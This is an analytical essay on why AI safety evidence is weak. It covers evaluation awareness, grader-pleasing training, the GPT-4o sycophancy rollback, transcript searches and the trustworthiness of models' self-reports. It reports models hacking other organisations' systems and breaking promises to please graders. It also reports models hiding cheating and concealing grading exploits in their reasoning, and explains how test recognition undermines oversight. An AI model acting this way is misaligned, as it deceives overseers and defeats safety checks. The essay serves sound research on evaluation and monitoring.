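Whether a model recognises a test matters only if it acts on that recognition, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects several results. Abdelnabi and Salem altered test awareness inside models and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

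Some of the disagreement may come from treating all tests as alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests more often, by 24 to 46 percentage points, when its reasoning described a test of how well it followed instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. A model that recognises a test must still infer what the tester wants, and it may be wrong.

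A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic found this when it built a simulated version of the security exercises in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. They were right, so the figures may overstate how often the models would take such actions if they knew that real people could suffer.

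However, the original incidents happened on the real internet, and Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings there as a simulation. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this conclusion when unsure, because so much of their training is in simulations. A tester can't dismiss a failure just because the model knew it was in a test, since the same model may mistake a real situation for a test, as GPT-5.2 did with one conversation in 20.

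### The limit on what clean tests can show

Suppose a safe model passes every test. An unsafe model recognises the whole set of tests with probability q and then behaves well throughout. Otherwise it fails each test with probability d, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all n tests is:

q + (1 − q)(1 − d)^n

A safe model's chance is 1, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is:

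1 / [q + (1 − q)(1 − d)^n]

As n grows, (1 − d)^n shrinks towards zero, but q stays the same. The ratio can therefore never exceed 1/q, however many tests anyone runs.

Suppose a safe model passes every test, while an unsafe one has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test if it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. If the unsafe model never recognises a test, 100 clean results are about 169 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one, which would take a reader from even odds to 99 per cent confidence that the model is safe. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well throughout, the clean results are only about twice as likely to come from a safe model, and the reader reaches only 67 per cent. Another 100 clean tests would hardly change that.

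The result is quite different if the model has an even chance of recognising each test independently. It then fails each one with probability 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, and passes all 100 with probability 0.975^100, or about 8 per cent. That is about 13 times the probability for a model that recognises none of the tests, and the ratio keeps growing with more tests.

| How the unsafe model recognises tests | Ratio after 100 clean tests | Ratio after 200 clean tests |
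|---|---|---|
| Never | 169 | 28,500 |
| Half the time, separately for each test | 13 | 158 |
| All of them or none, with even chances | 2 | 2 |

Real test sets are probably closer to the bottom row than to the middle one, because their tests tend to share a format, and format seems to be what reveals them as tests. A developer would learn more from 100 tests by several unconnected teams than from 100 variations on one template.

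The detection rates above are not estimates of q, because a model counts towards q only if it recognises the tests and behaves well as a result. If all unsafe models could recognise a set of tests but only one in ten would change its behaviour, q would be 0.1 and the limit would be 10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Nobody has a good estimate of q for any leading model, so nobody knows how much evidence a clean result on a recognisable test provides. An outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, which was sensible, since even a perfect result might have meant very little.

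### Training to please the grader

A model could also do well in tests without distinguishing them from real use, if it has learned to do whatever it predicts a grader will reward. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automatic one, scores outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but a model that learned to predict what the grader rewards would score just as well.

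In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that required breaking a promise to a supervisor.

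| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention a grader, behaviour changed much less during training.

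This was one training run, without safety training, so the results do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have had side effects, since both early copies broke the promise less often than the same version had before reading any documents, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient. But comparing the two copies controls for most of that, and a gap of 78 points is hard to explain in any other way.

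If the grader of a safety test rewards safe behaviour, a model whose goal is to please graders and a model that shares its developer's goals will both pass. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two, so it gives no evidence about which model is being tested, however many times the test is repeated. The two models would behave differently when nobody is grading or when the grader makes mistakes, but those situations are the hardest to reproduce in a test.

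### The GPT-4o update

Tests can also miss a fault that the model does nothing to hide. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The rollout finished on April 25, the problem was clear within two days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

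OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although its researchers had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge the trial with users. A flattering model was probably more likely than an honest one to do well in that trial, so the update's success should, if anything, have raised suspicion of flattery.

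OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its expert testers. That may be right, but it is easier to say in hindsight. If experienced testers often feel that a new model is slightly off and nothing turns out to be wrong, the feeling is weak evidence. OpenAI did not report how often that happens. It has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when the test metrics are good.

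### High scores and novices in a laboratory

In the GPT-4o case, tests made a model look safer than it was, but tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Models beat experts on written questions about biology and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and many people have inferred that a beginner with a chatbot could do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference with beginners in a laboratory.

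Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

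So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. There were also signs that AI helped somewhat, since people who had it got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.7 to 2.6). The trial therefore counts against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it does not show that they had no effect, and much stronger models have come out since.

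*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect when beginners worked only at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the contrast makes sense because a laboratory experiment can fail through clumsy handling or contamination, which written questions don't test.

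A written test that is easier than the practical work it stands in for can overstate what a model can do. This error is less worrying for someone who wants to rule out harm, because a low score is still some evidence that the model cannot help with the harder practical work. But a high score does not show that the danger is real, and a developer that treated it as proof would restrict a lot of harmless research for little benefit.

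### Searches that find nothing

Developers also search transcripts of their models' past activity for bad behaviour. This doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally in a new test, but the search can miss incidents. If it would miss a fraction m of them, finding nothing favours there having been no incidents over there having been one, with a likelihood ratio of 1/m.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident, because the AI agent the company used to choose which transcripts to search overlooked the set containing it. Searching the chosen transcripts more carefully would not have found the incident. Similarly, running more tests does not help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

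The wider search that followed had two stages. The first looked for signs such as web addresses and passed on 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four proves less than it seems to. A search that missed 53 per cent of such incidents would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all four:

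(1 − 0.53)^4 ≈ 0.05

On that pessimistic assumption, the failure to find a fifth incident has a ratio of only about 1.9. The true ratio is probably much higher, since almost any use of the internet leaves a web address behind. But the searchers already knew what the four incidents looked like, so their success is weak evidence that they would find incidents of a different kind. Anthropic could measure m better by having another team plant realistic transcripts for the searchers to find.

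### The assumptions behind evaluations

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, tried to list what must be true for tests to support the claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Testers rarely test a dangerous ability directly. They use a safer substitute, called a proxy task, and assume that a model that fails it would also fail at the dangerous task. To give warning about future models, they look for precursors, lesser abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

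| Assumption | Whether anyone could justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Testers have thought of every relevant route to harm | Perhaps for misuse by people, but much harder for a model acting by itself |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for a model acting by itself |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for a model acting by itself |
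| **Future models** | |
| Testers have thought of every route open to the next models | Perhaps for misuse in time, but not feasible for a model acting by itself |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursors well | Much the same as for existing models |
| Dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers have brought out the precursors fully | Much the same as for existing models |
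| The precursors appear early enough for people to react | Not at present |
| Testers track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers have to report it honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Only with a track record, which did not exist in 2024 |

The list is about what models can do, but most of it also applies to how they tend to behave. The first assumption failed in OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o, because they didn't include a test for flattery. The laboratory trial doesn't contradict the second assumption, which concerns only models that fail the proxy. Evaluation awareness could make the third false, since a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

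Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend a list of their assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. By their own account, nobody can currently defend several of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop work on the most advanced models at once. Publishing the list would be useful even without that penalty, because a reader who disagreed with a developer's conclusion could see which assumption they disagreed about.

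### Forecasts checked against real use

The most direct way to learn whether tests predict use is to write down a prediction before release and compare it with what happens. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or misleading the user about tools, and counted how often each occurred. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

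Over three of those releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where the rate of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 classed about 5 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, so evaluation awareness probably distorted the results very little.

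For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate where rates changed a lot. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which they think they can reduce.

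The forecast closely matched the figure used to check it partly because the same graders produced both. Any misbehaviour they cannot detect would be missing from each. The main study also left out business customers and coding agents, whose mistakes can do more damage than a bad reply in a chat.

More of these comparisons would largely settle the question for failures that happen often enough to be counted. Developers would have to publish their forecasts before each release and let somebody else check the results, using graders that had no part in the forecast. The forecasts would also need to cover agents and come from several companies. Outsiders can already do a rough version. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the method still predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the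 time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this as a way for governments and independent researchers to study how models behave under realistic conditions.

Rare catastrophes need different evidence. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and waiting for it to appear in use would defeat the purpose of testing. Researchers would instead have to estimate q by finding out how often an unsafe model could behave well throughout a set of tests and badly afterwards. One way to start is to train models to do this and see whether testers can pick them out without being told which they are. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as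 it did with real users. If that worked on many such models, including ones whose makers had tried to make the difference hard to find, a clean result would be considerably stronger evidence of safety. If it worked only on easy cases, q would remain unknown and the limit of 1/q would still apply.

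## Whether an AI system's own statements count as evidence

A tester who cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether it has hidden aims could ask it. Questioning often helps with witnesses and job applicants, but hearers normally judge a statement partly by what they already know about the speaker. When a model describes itself, the speaker is what the tester is trying to learn about. A dishonest model with hidden aims would probably deny having them, which is also what an honest model without any would do.

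Hume and Reid disagreed about whether hearers need positive reasons to believe a speaker, but both were writing about human speakers. Some philosophers deny that a machine can give testimony.

### Whether an AI system can testify

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the view that AI systems cannot give testimony: a testifier must intend to tell someone something, must be answerable for whether it is true, and must be something people can trust and not just rely on. On the usual view, AI systems meet none of these conditions.

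The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls the automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" for similar reasons. But she accepts that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated still has grounds for believing the train times, presumably because competent people run the information system. So even if AI systems can't testify, their statements may be evidence, provided that something makes the statements depend on the facts.

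Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for statements that meet three conditions. The statement expresses a proposition, a machine generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and hearers experience it much as they would a person's words. None of these conditions concerns accuracy, so classifying a statement as AI-testimony does not help anyone decide whether to believe it.

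The alternative is to treat an AI system as an instrument, like a thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, thinks both categories are useful and that the choice between them depends on the hearer. A hearer who takes the output at face value regards the system as a testifier, while one who works out a different conclusion from the output regards it as an instrument. One of Iizuka's examples is a clock that its owner keeps ten minutes fast. The owner can still learn the time from it because the error is stable. In the same way, a translator who has noticed that ChatGPT keeps mistranslating a certain technical term can correct it and use the rest.

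People can treat some of an AI system's outputs as instrument readings to be interpreted while taking others at face value. Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the roughly 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They treated each flag as a reading that needed interpretation, but they largely accepted that the exchanges Sonnet 5 hadn't flagged were not high risk.

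Hearers who take statements at face value can still ignore the ones that seem wrong. Let a be the share of a system's statements that are true, and b the chance that the hearer correctly judges a statement, whether it is true or false. Iizuka calculates the chance that a statement the hearer accepts is true:

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If 60 per cent of the statements are true and the hearer judges 90 per cent of them correctly, about 93 per cent of the statements the hearer accepts are true. A hearer who can only guess judges 50 per cent correctly, and only 60 per cent of the accepted statements are true, the same share as before filtering. Most people are close to guessing when they judge a model's statements about its own aims, so filtering helps little with those.

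### When to defer to an AI system

Some AI systems are more accurate than human experts at narrow tasks such as reading certain medical scans. Preemptionism is the view that a person who recognises such a system as an authority should replace their own reasons with its verdict. Preemptionists argue that if the system is right more often than the person, mixing in the person's own judgement will only make them wrong more often.

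In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should instead add the system's output to their other evidence. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question about scans correctly 95 per cent of the time, a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 99 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the system is right about 83 per cent of the time. If the doctor has to choose at once, she should therefore side with the system, as preemptionists say. But if she had discarded her own opinion, she would be 95 per cent confident whether or not they agreed, and would not know which scans needed a second look.

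On Lange's account, people should defer by default to a system that has earned it, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider

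People can justify trusting a system that reads scans because they can compare its answers with biopsies. Nobody has a comparable set of confirmed answers about which advanced models have hidden aims, so a model can't build up a track record that would justify trusting its judgment of its own safety.

### The credibility trap

Training also shapes what models say about themselves. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, calls the resulting problem the credibility trap. If a developer trains a model to deny being conscious, its denials may only reflect that training. If the developer trains it to claim consciousness or to express uncertainty, those statements are suspect for the same reason. Petruzella concludes that any way of training a model makes its statements about its inner states less credible.

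If developers train every model to say "I am safe", and safe and unsafe models learn to say it equally often, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of safety, however fluently or often a model says it. A model that has learned to say whatever its grader rewards, as the later version of o3 largely had, would easily pass this training.

An admission of hidden aims can be more informative than a denial, because it goes against the model's training. Suppose a model without hidden aims denies having any 99 per cent of the time, and a model with hidden aims does so 95 per cent of the time.

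| What the model says | Likelihood ratio | Chance of hidden aims, from even odds | Chance of hidden aims, from 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no hidden aims" | 1.04 in favour of safety | 49% | just under 1% |
| "I have hidden aims" | 5 in favour of hidden aims | 83% | about 5% |

After an admission, someone who began with little suspicion should still think the model is probably fine, but a 5 per cent chance that it is not is enough to justify an investigation.

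The ratio of 5 depends on safe models rarely making false admissions. If the questioner presses the model, or asks it to imagine being a rogue AI, safe models may confess nearly as often as unsafe ones. Training can have the same effect. A developer that rewards models for sounding candid about their faults will get more admissions from safe and unsafe models alike, so each admission will be weaker evidence.

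A model's silence can be even harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its internal monitoring, and the models did not mention certain gaps in coverage or some simple ways to switch the monitoring off. They may not have known about these weaknesses, but a model that knew about them and hoped to use them would also have left them out. The result is therefore evidence only against the possibility that the models knew and were willing to say so. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. When researchers told this model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide it.

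### The inconsistency critique

People who dismiss what models say about themselves may be applying a double standard. Petruzella observes that most users treat AI output on other subjects as testimony, since they argue with it, accept its corrections and act on it. But when a model says it finds a problem interesting, they reply that it is only repeating patterns from its training data. Its statements about the Battle of Hastings also come from its training data, and people don't dismiss them for that reason. People also tend to accept a model's denial that it has feelings but explain away a claim to have them, although training could have produced either.

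Petruzella objects that people who would reach the same verdict on any evidence could not tell if a later system were different. This critique does not imply that models have feelings or that anyone should believe them when they say they do.

Petruzella thinks the strongest reply is that the two subjects differ. In principle, someone could trace a model's statements about history through its training data to historians who examined evidence. But the same data describes the inner lives of humans, so a model may have learned the vocabulary of feelings without any access to its own states.

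Petruzella answers that people trust AI on factual matters mainly because they can check what it says, and that they have seldom traced where a statement came from. People can't trace another person's report of pain to an outside source either. The defender can respond that humans are biologically alike, so it is reasonable to suppose that other people's reports of pain mean much the same as one's own. Petruzella accepts that this response has force, but asks which biological features matter and whether a machine could have something equivalent.

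The reply seems right about feelings for now, because there is no independent measure of what a model feels, if it feels anything. Petruzella's example does little to change that. In it, Claude Opus 4.5 reports something like caring about a philosophical problem, along with uncertainty about whether this comes from imitating human text, from its training or from its architecture. Petruzella thinks simple explanations based on training do not obviously predict such specific uncertainty. But a model could have learned these distinctions from the large amount that people have written about machine minds.

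Many self-reports that matter for safety concern what a model did or noticed rather than what it feels. Researchers can sometimes check independently whether a model deleted a file, noticed a test or relied on a hint, and the reply gives no reason to ignore what models say about such matters. Petruzella recommends giving affirmations and denials the same initial weight and asking what training might have produced each. Admissions can still end up with more weight than denials if training pushed the model towards denial and not towards confession.

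### Tests of self-reports and written reasoning

Researchers can test a model's self-reports by changing something inside the model and asking whether it detects the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as bread. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported an injected thought.

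By the 3/n rule, the rate of false reports was probably below 3 per cent. In this experiment at least, a report of an injected thought was therefore fairly good evidence that one had been injected, with a likelihood ratio of at least 6 or 7. A denial was very weak evidence that nothing had been injected, with a ratio of only about 1.25, because the model missed 80 per cent of the real injections.

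The experiment shows that a model's self-reports can sometimes depend on its internal states, which some sceptics had doubted, but it doesn't show that a model would report an aim it had learned to hide. An injected concept is much simpler than a hidden aim, and Opus 4.1 had no reason to conceal the injections. Opus 4.1 is also an old model now.

Even a correct self-report may not draw on any special self-knowledge. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models act as research agents. The agents proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, and forecast whether each experiment would reach a threshold they had set. Their forecasts were better than using the average success rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the original paper and the written plans. Designing the experiments apparently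 gave the agents no useful information beyond what they had written down.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

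In a second experiment, the team trained a model on tasks with a grading flaw it could exploit. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time. In five of the six sets of tasks, it mentioned the exploit in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it failed to mention it 75 per cent of the time. On that figure, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is only about 1.3 times as likely when a hint had no influence as when it did. Written reasoning is probably more informative on harder tasks than this suggests, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down but may need to write out the steps of a long plan. Developers have also learned a good deal from incriminating reasoning, for example when Claude models described real targets as simulations. But this advantage may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute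 reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most advanced models.

### Claude's review of the August Risk Report

Anthropic took the unusual step of asking an instance of Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report. That section assessed the danger from several models, including Mythos 5 itself. The model's task was to check whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The reviewer had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

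The review began by pointing out that a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful to what Anthropic believed, and made three criticisms, which Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) sets out together with the company's answers:

| Claude's criticism | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| One passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had repeatedly failed | Fair, and worth addressing in more detail given more time |
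| The company had redacted the whole of an especially informative incident when it could have published a summary | Also fair, and worth addressing in more detail given more time |
| The rise in the risk rating was due to other developers' systems, not Anthropic's | Somewhat overstated, because incidents with its own systems had also added to the uncertainty |

Anthropic added some qualifications to the section in response, but published it without fully addressing the first two criticisms. The review disclosed that senior people at the company had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. It concluded that "low" was defensible and that the arguments might support an even lower rating, but warned that those arguments relied heavily on current models being poor at evading oversight and would weaken as models improved.

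The favourable conclusion deserves very little weight, since a misaligned model would have had good reason to write the same thing. The first two criticisms are more useful because readers can believe them without trusting Claude. They concern records that other people at Anthropic could look up, and the company accepted both criticisms although they made its report look worse. The first criticism also casts some doubt on Anthropic's test results, because some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

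The third criticism is the only one that would have made Claude models look safer, and the only one that Anthropic disputed. One disputed point doesn't show that the reviewer was biased, but readers should discount a criticism like this until somebody has checked it.

Neither Claude's review nor METR's had both wide access to the company's records and independence from the models under review. Claude had seen much more of the records than Jurkovic and colleagues at METR, who worked from the internal report alone, but METR was far more independent.

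### How well models judge safety research

Models seem to be much worse at judging whether a safety argument is good than at comparing a draft with internal records. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans.

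A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20, so even the best result, 60 per cent, is hard to distinguish from luck. If that figure is accurate, the model's preference has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with about 3.3 for a human expert's. Newer models have not clearly improved. Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

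Kanke's research agents did little better at ranking their own proposals. Their top choice matched the reviewers' favourite experiment more often than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that it did so more often than the experiment the agent had written down first. The reviewers in that study were themselves AI models, so the result is less secure than one based on human experts. Research proposals also differ from risk reports, and a model might be better at finding flaws in an argument than at choosing between two plans. Until someone tests that, Lange's first reason for withholding deference applies to Claude's verdict that "low" was defensible.

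### Making self-reports checkable

The simplest improvement is to ask models about particular events instead of their general character. People can check a statement like "I ran the tests twice and reported only the second result" against a log, whereas "I am honest" gives them nothing specific to look up. If a model often gets checkable details wrong, its statements about details that nobody can check deserve less belief.

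To test statements about internal states, researchers can use the approach in Lindsey's experiment, planting a hidden aim in some copies of a model and not in others. They can then ask every copy about its aims and measure the rates of correct and false reports, which give a likelihood ratio for that kind of statement. As with auditing games, the result might not hold for aims that arise by accident, or for a model trained to hide its aims. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for each new version, as Petruzella recommends for any conclusion about what a model's self-reports mean.

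Kanke's comparison with a fresh copy suggests checking whether a second model, given the same records, can predict the first model's behaviour as well as the first model can. If it can, the first model's account of itself adds nothing to the records. If the first model consistently predicts better, it has information that the records lack, and investigators have a reason to question it further.

Developers could help by publishing which statements about itself they have trained a model to make or avoid. A reader who knew that a developer had penalised a model for every admission of misbehaviour would give the model's denials almost no weight. Petruzella also wants people to specify in advance which observations would change their minds, such as internal activity that matches the reports, or answers that change when someone slightly rewords the question.

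Claude's review can already be partly checked. METR's staff inside Anthropic could look at the redacted incident and say publicly whether Claude was right that Anthropic could have released a summary of it.

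## Whether people's trust follows the evidence

METR's staff can check Claude's review, but most people who use Claude will never read the review or hear of METR. They still have some idea of how far they can trust AI systems, and they act on it every day. To learn what their trust is based on, and not just what would justify it, researchers have to ask people or watch what they do.

### Surveys of trust in AI

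The largest recent survey is by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither. More people used AI than were willing to trust it, in rich and poorer countries alike:

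| | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| Willing to trust AI systems | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Consider AI systems trustworthy | 58% | 52% | 69% |

People who trusted AI more also tended to use it more, but the correlation was only 0.48, so differences in trust account for less than a quarter of the variation in use. Respondents were more confident that AI gives accurate and useful output (65 per cent) than that it is safe, secure and ethical (52 per cent).

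The survey also asked whom people trust to develop and use AI in the public interest. Respondents had most confidence in universities, research bodies and healthcare institutions, and generally less in governments. Confidence in technology companies was high in emerging economies and lower in advanced ones. Four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks. That statement is easy to agree with, and KPMG, which helped fund the study, sells assurance services.

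Americans are more sceptical. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Half of them (49 per cent) used chatbots, and one in five used them for medical advice. The full results from Pew Research Center (2026) show how few people had much confidence in either the government or the companies:

| Level of confidence | In the US government to regulate AI effectively | In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
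|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 5% | 8% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much or none | 67% | 59% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

In 2024, 33 per cent of Americans had used a chatbot, although Pew worded that question slightly differently. The share with little or no confidence in the companies behind the chatbots was also 59 per cent that year. Chatbot use therefore rose by about half while trust in the companies did not change.

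### What stated trust leaves out

Someone can sensibly use an AI system they don't much trust. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe, for example, loses little if the answer is bad. The survey questions were about AI systems in general, or about broad uses such as healthcare, so the answers don't show whether people trust AI for the tasks it does well and distrust it for the rest.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. One user accepts exactly those 80 answers. Another accepts 80 answers at random, and so believes about 16 wrong ones and rejects about 16 right ones. Both could truthfully tell a survey that they rely on the chatbot 80 per cent of the time, which matches its accuracy, but only the first user's trust follows the evidence.

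People may also report their own habits inaccurately. Two-thirds of the employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. They could not have reported mistakes that nobody noticed.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent by 2024. The researchers suggest that people had used AI more and learned its limitations, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The first survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT, when many respondents were probably thinking of voice assistants or shopping recommendations, so some of the fall may come from people having a different technology in mind.

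### Relying on wrong advice

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by giving people advice already known to be right or wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases to diagnose with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent.

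If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered the doctors' scores by about 23 points on each. The doctors evidently caught some of the errors but missed others despite their training in AI. The study was small, and half the cases contained an error, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors go wrong with a system that seldom errs. They might watch such a system less closely.

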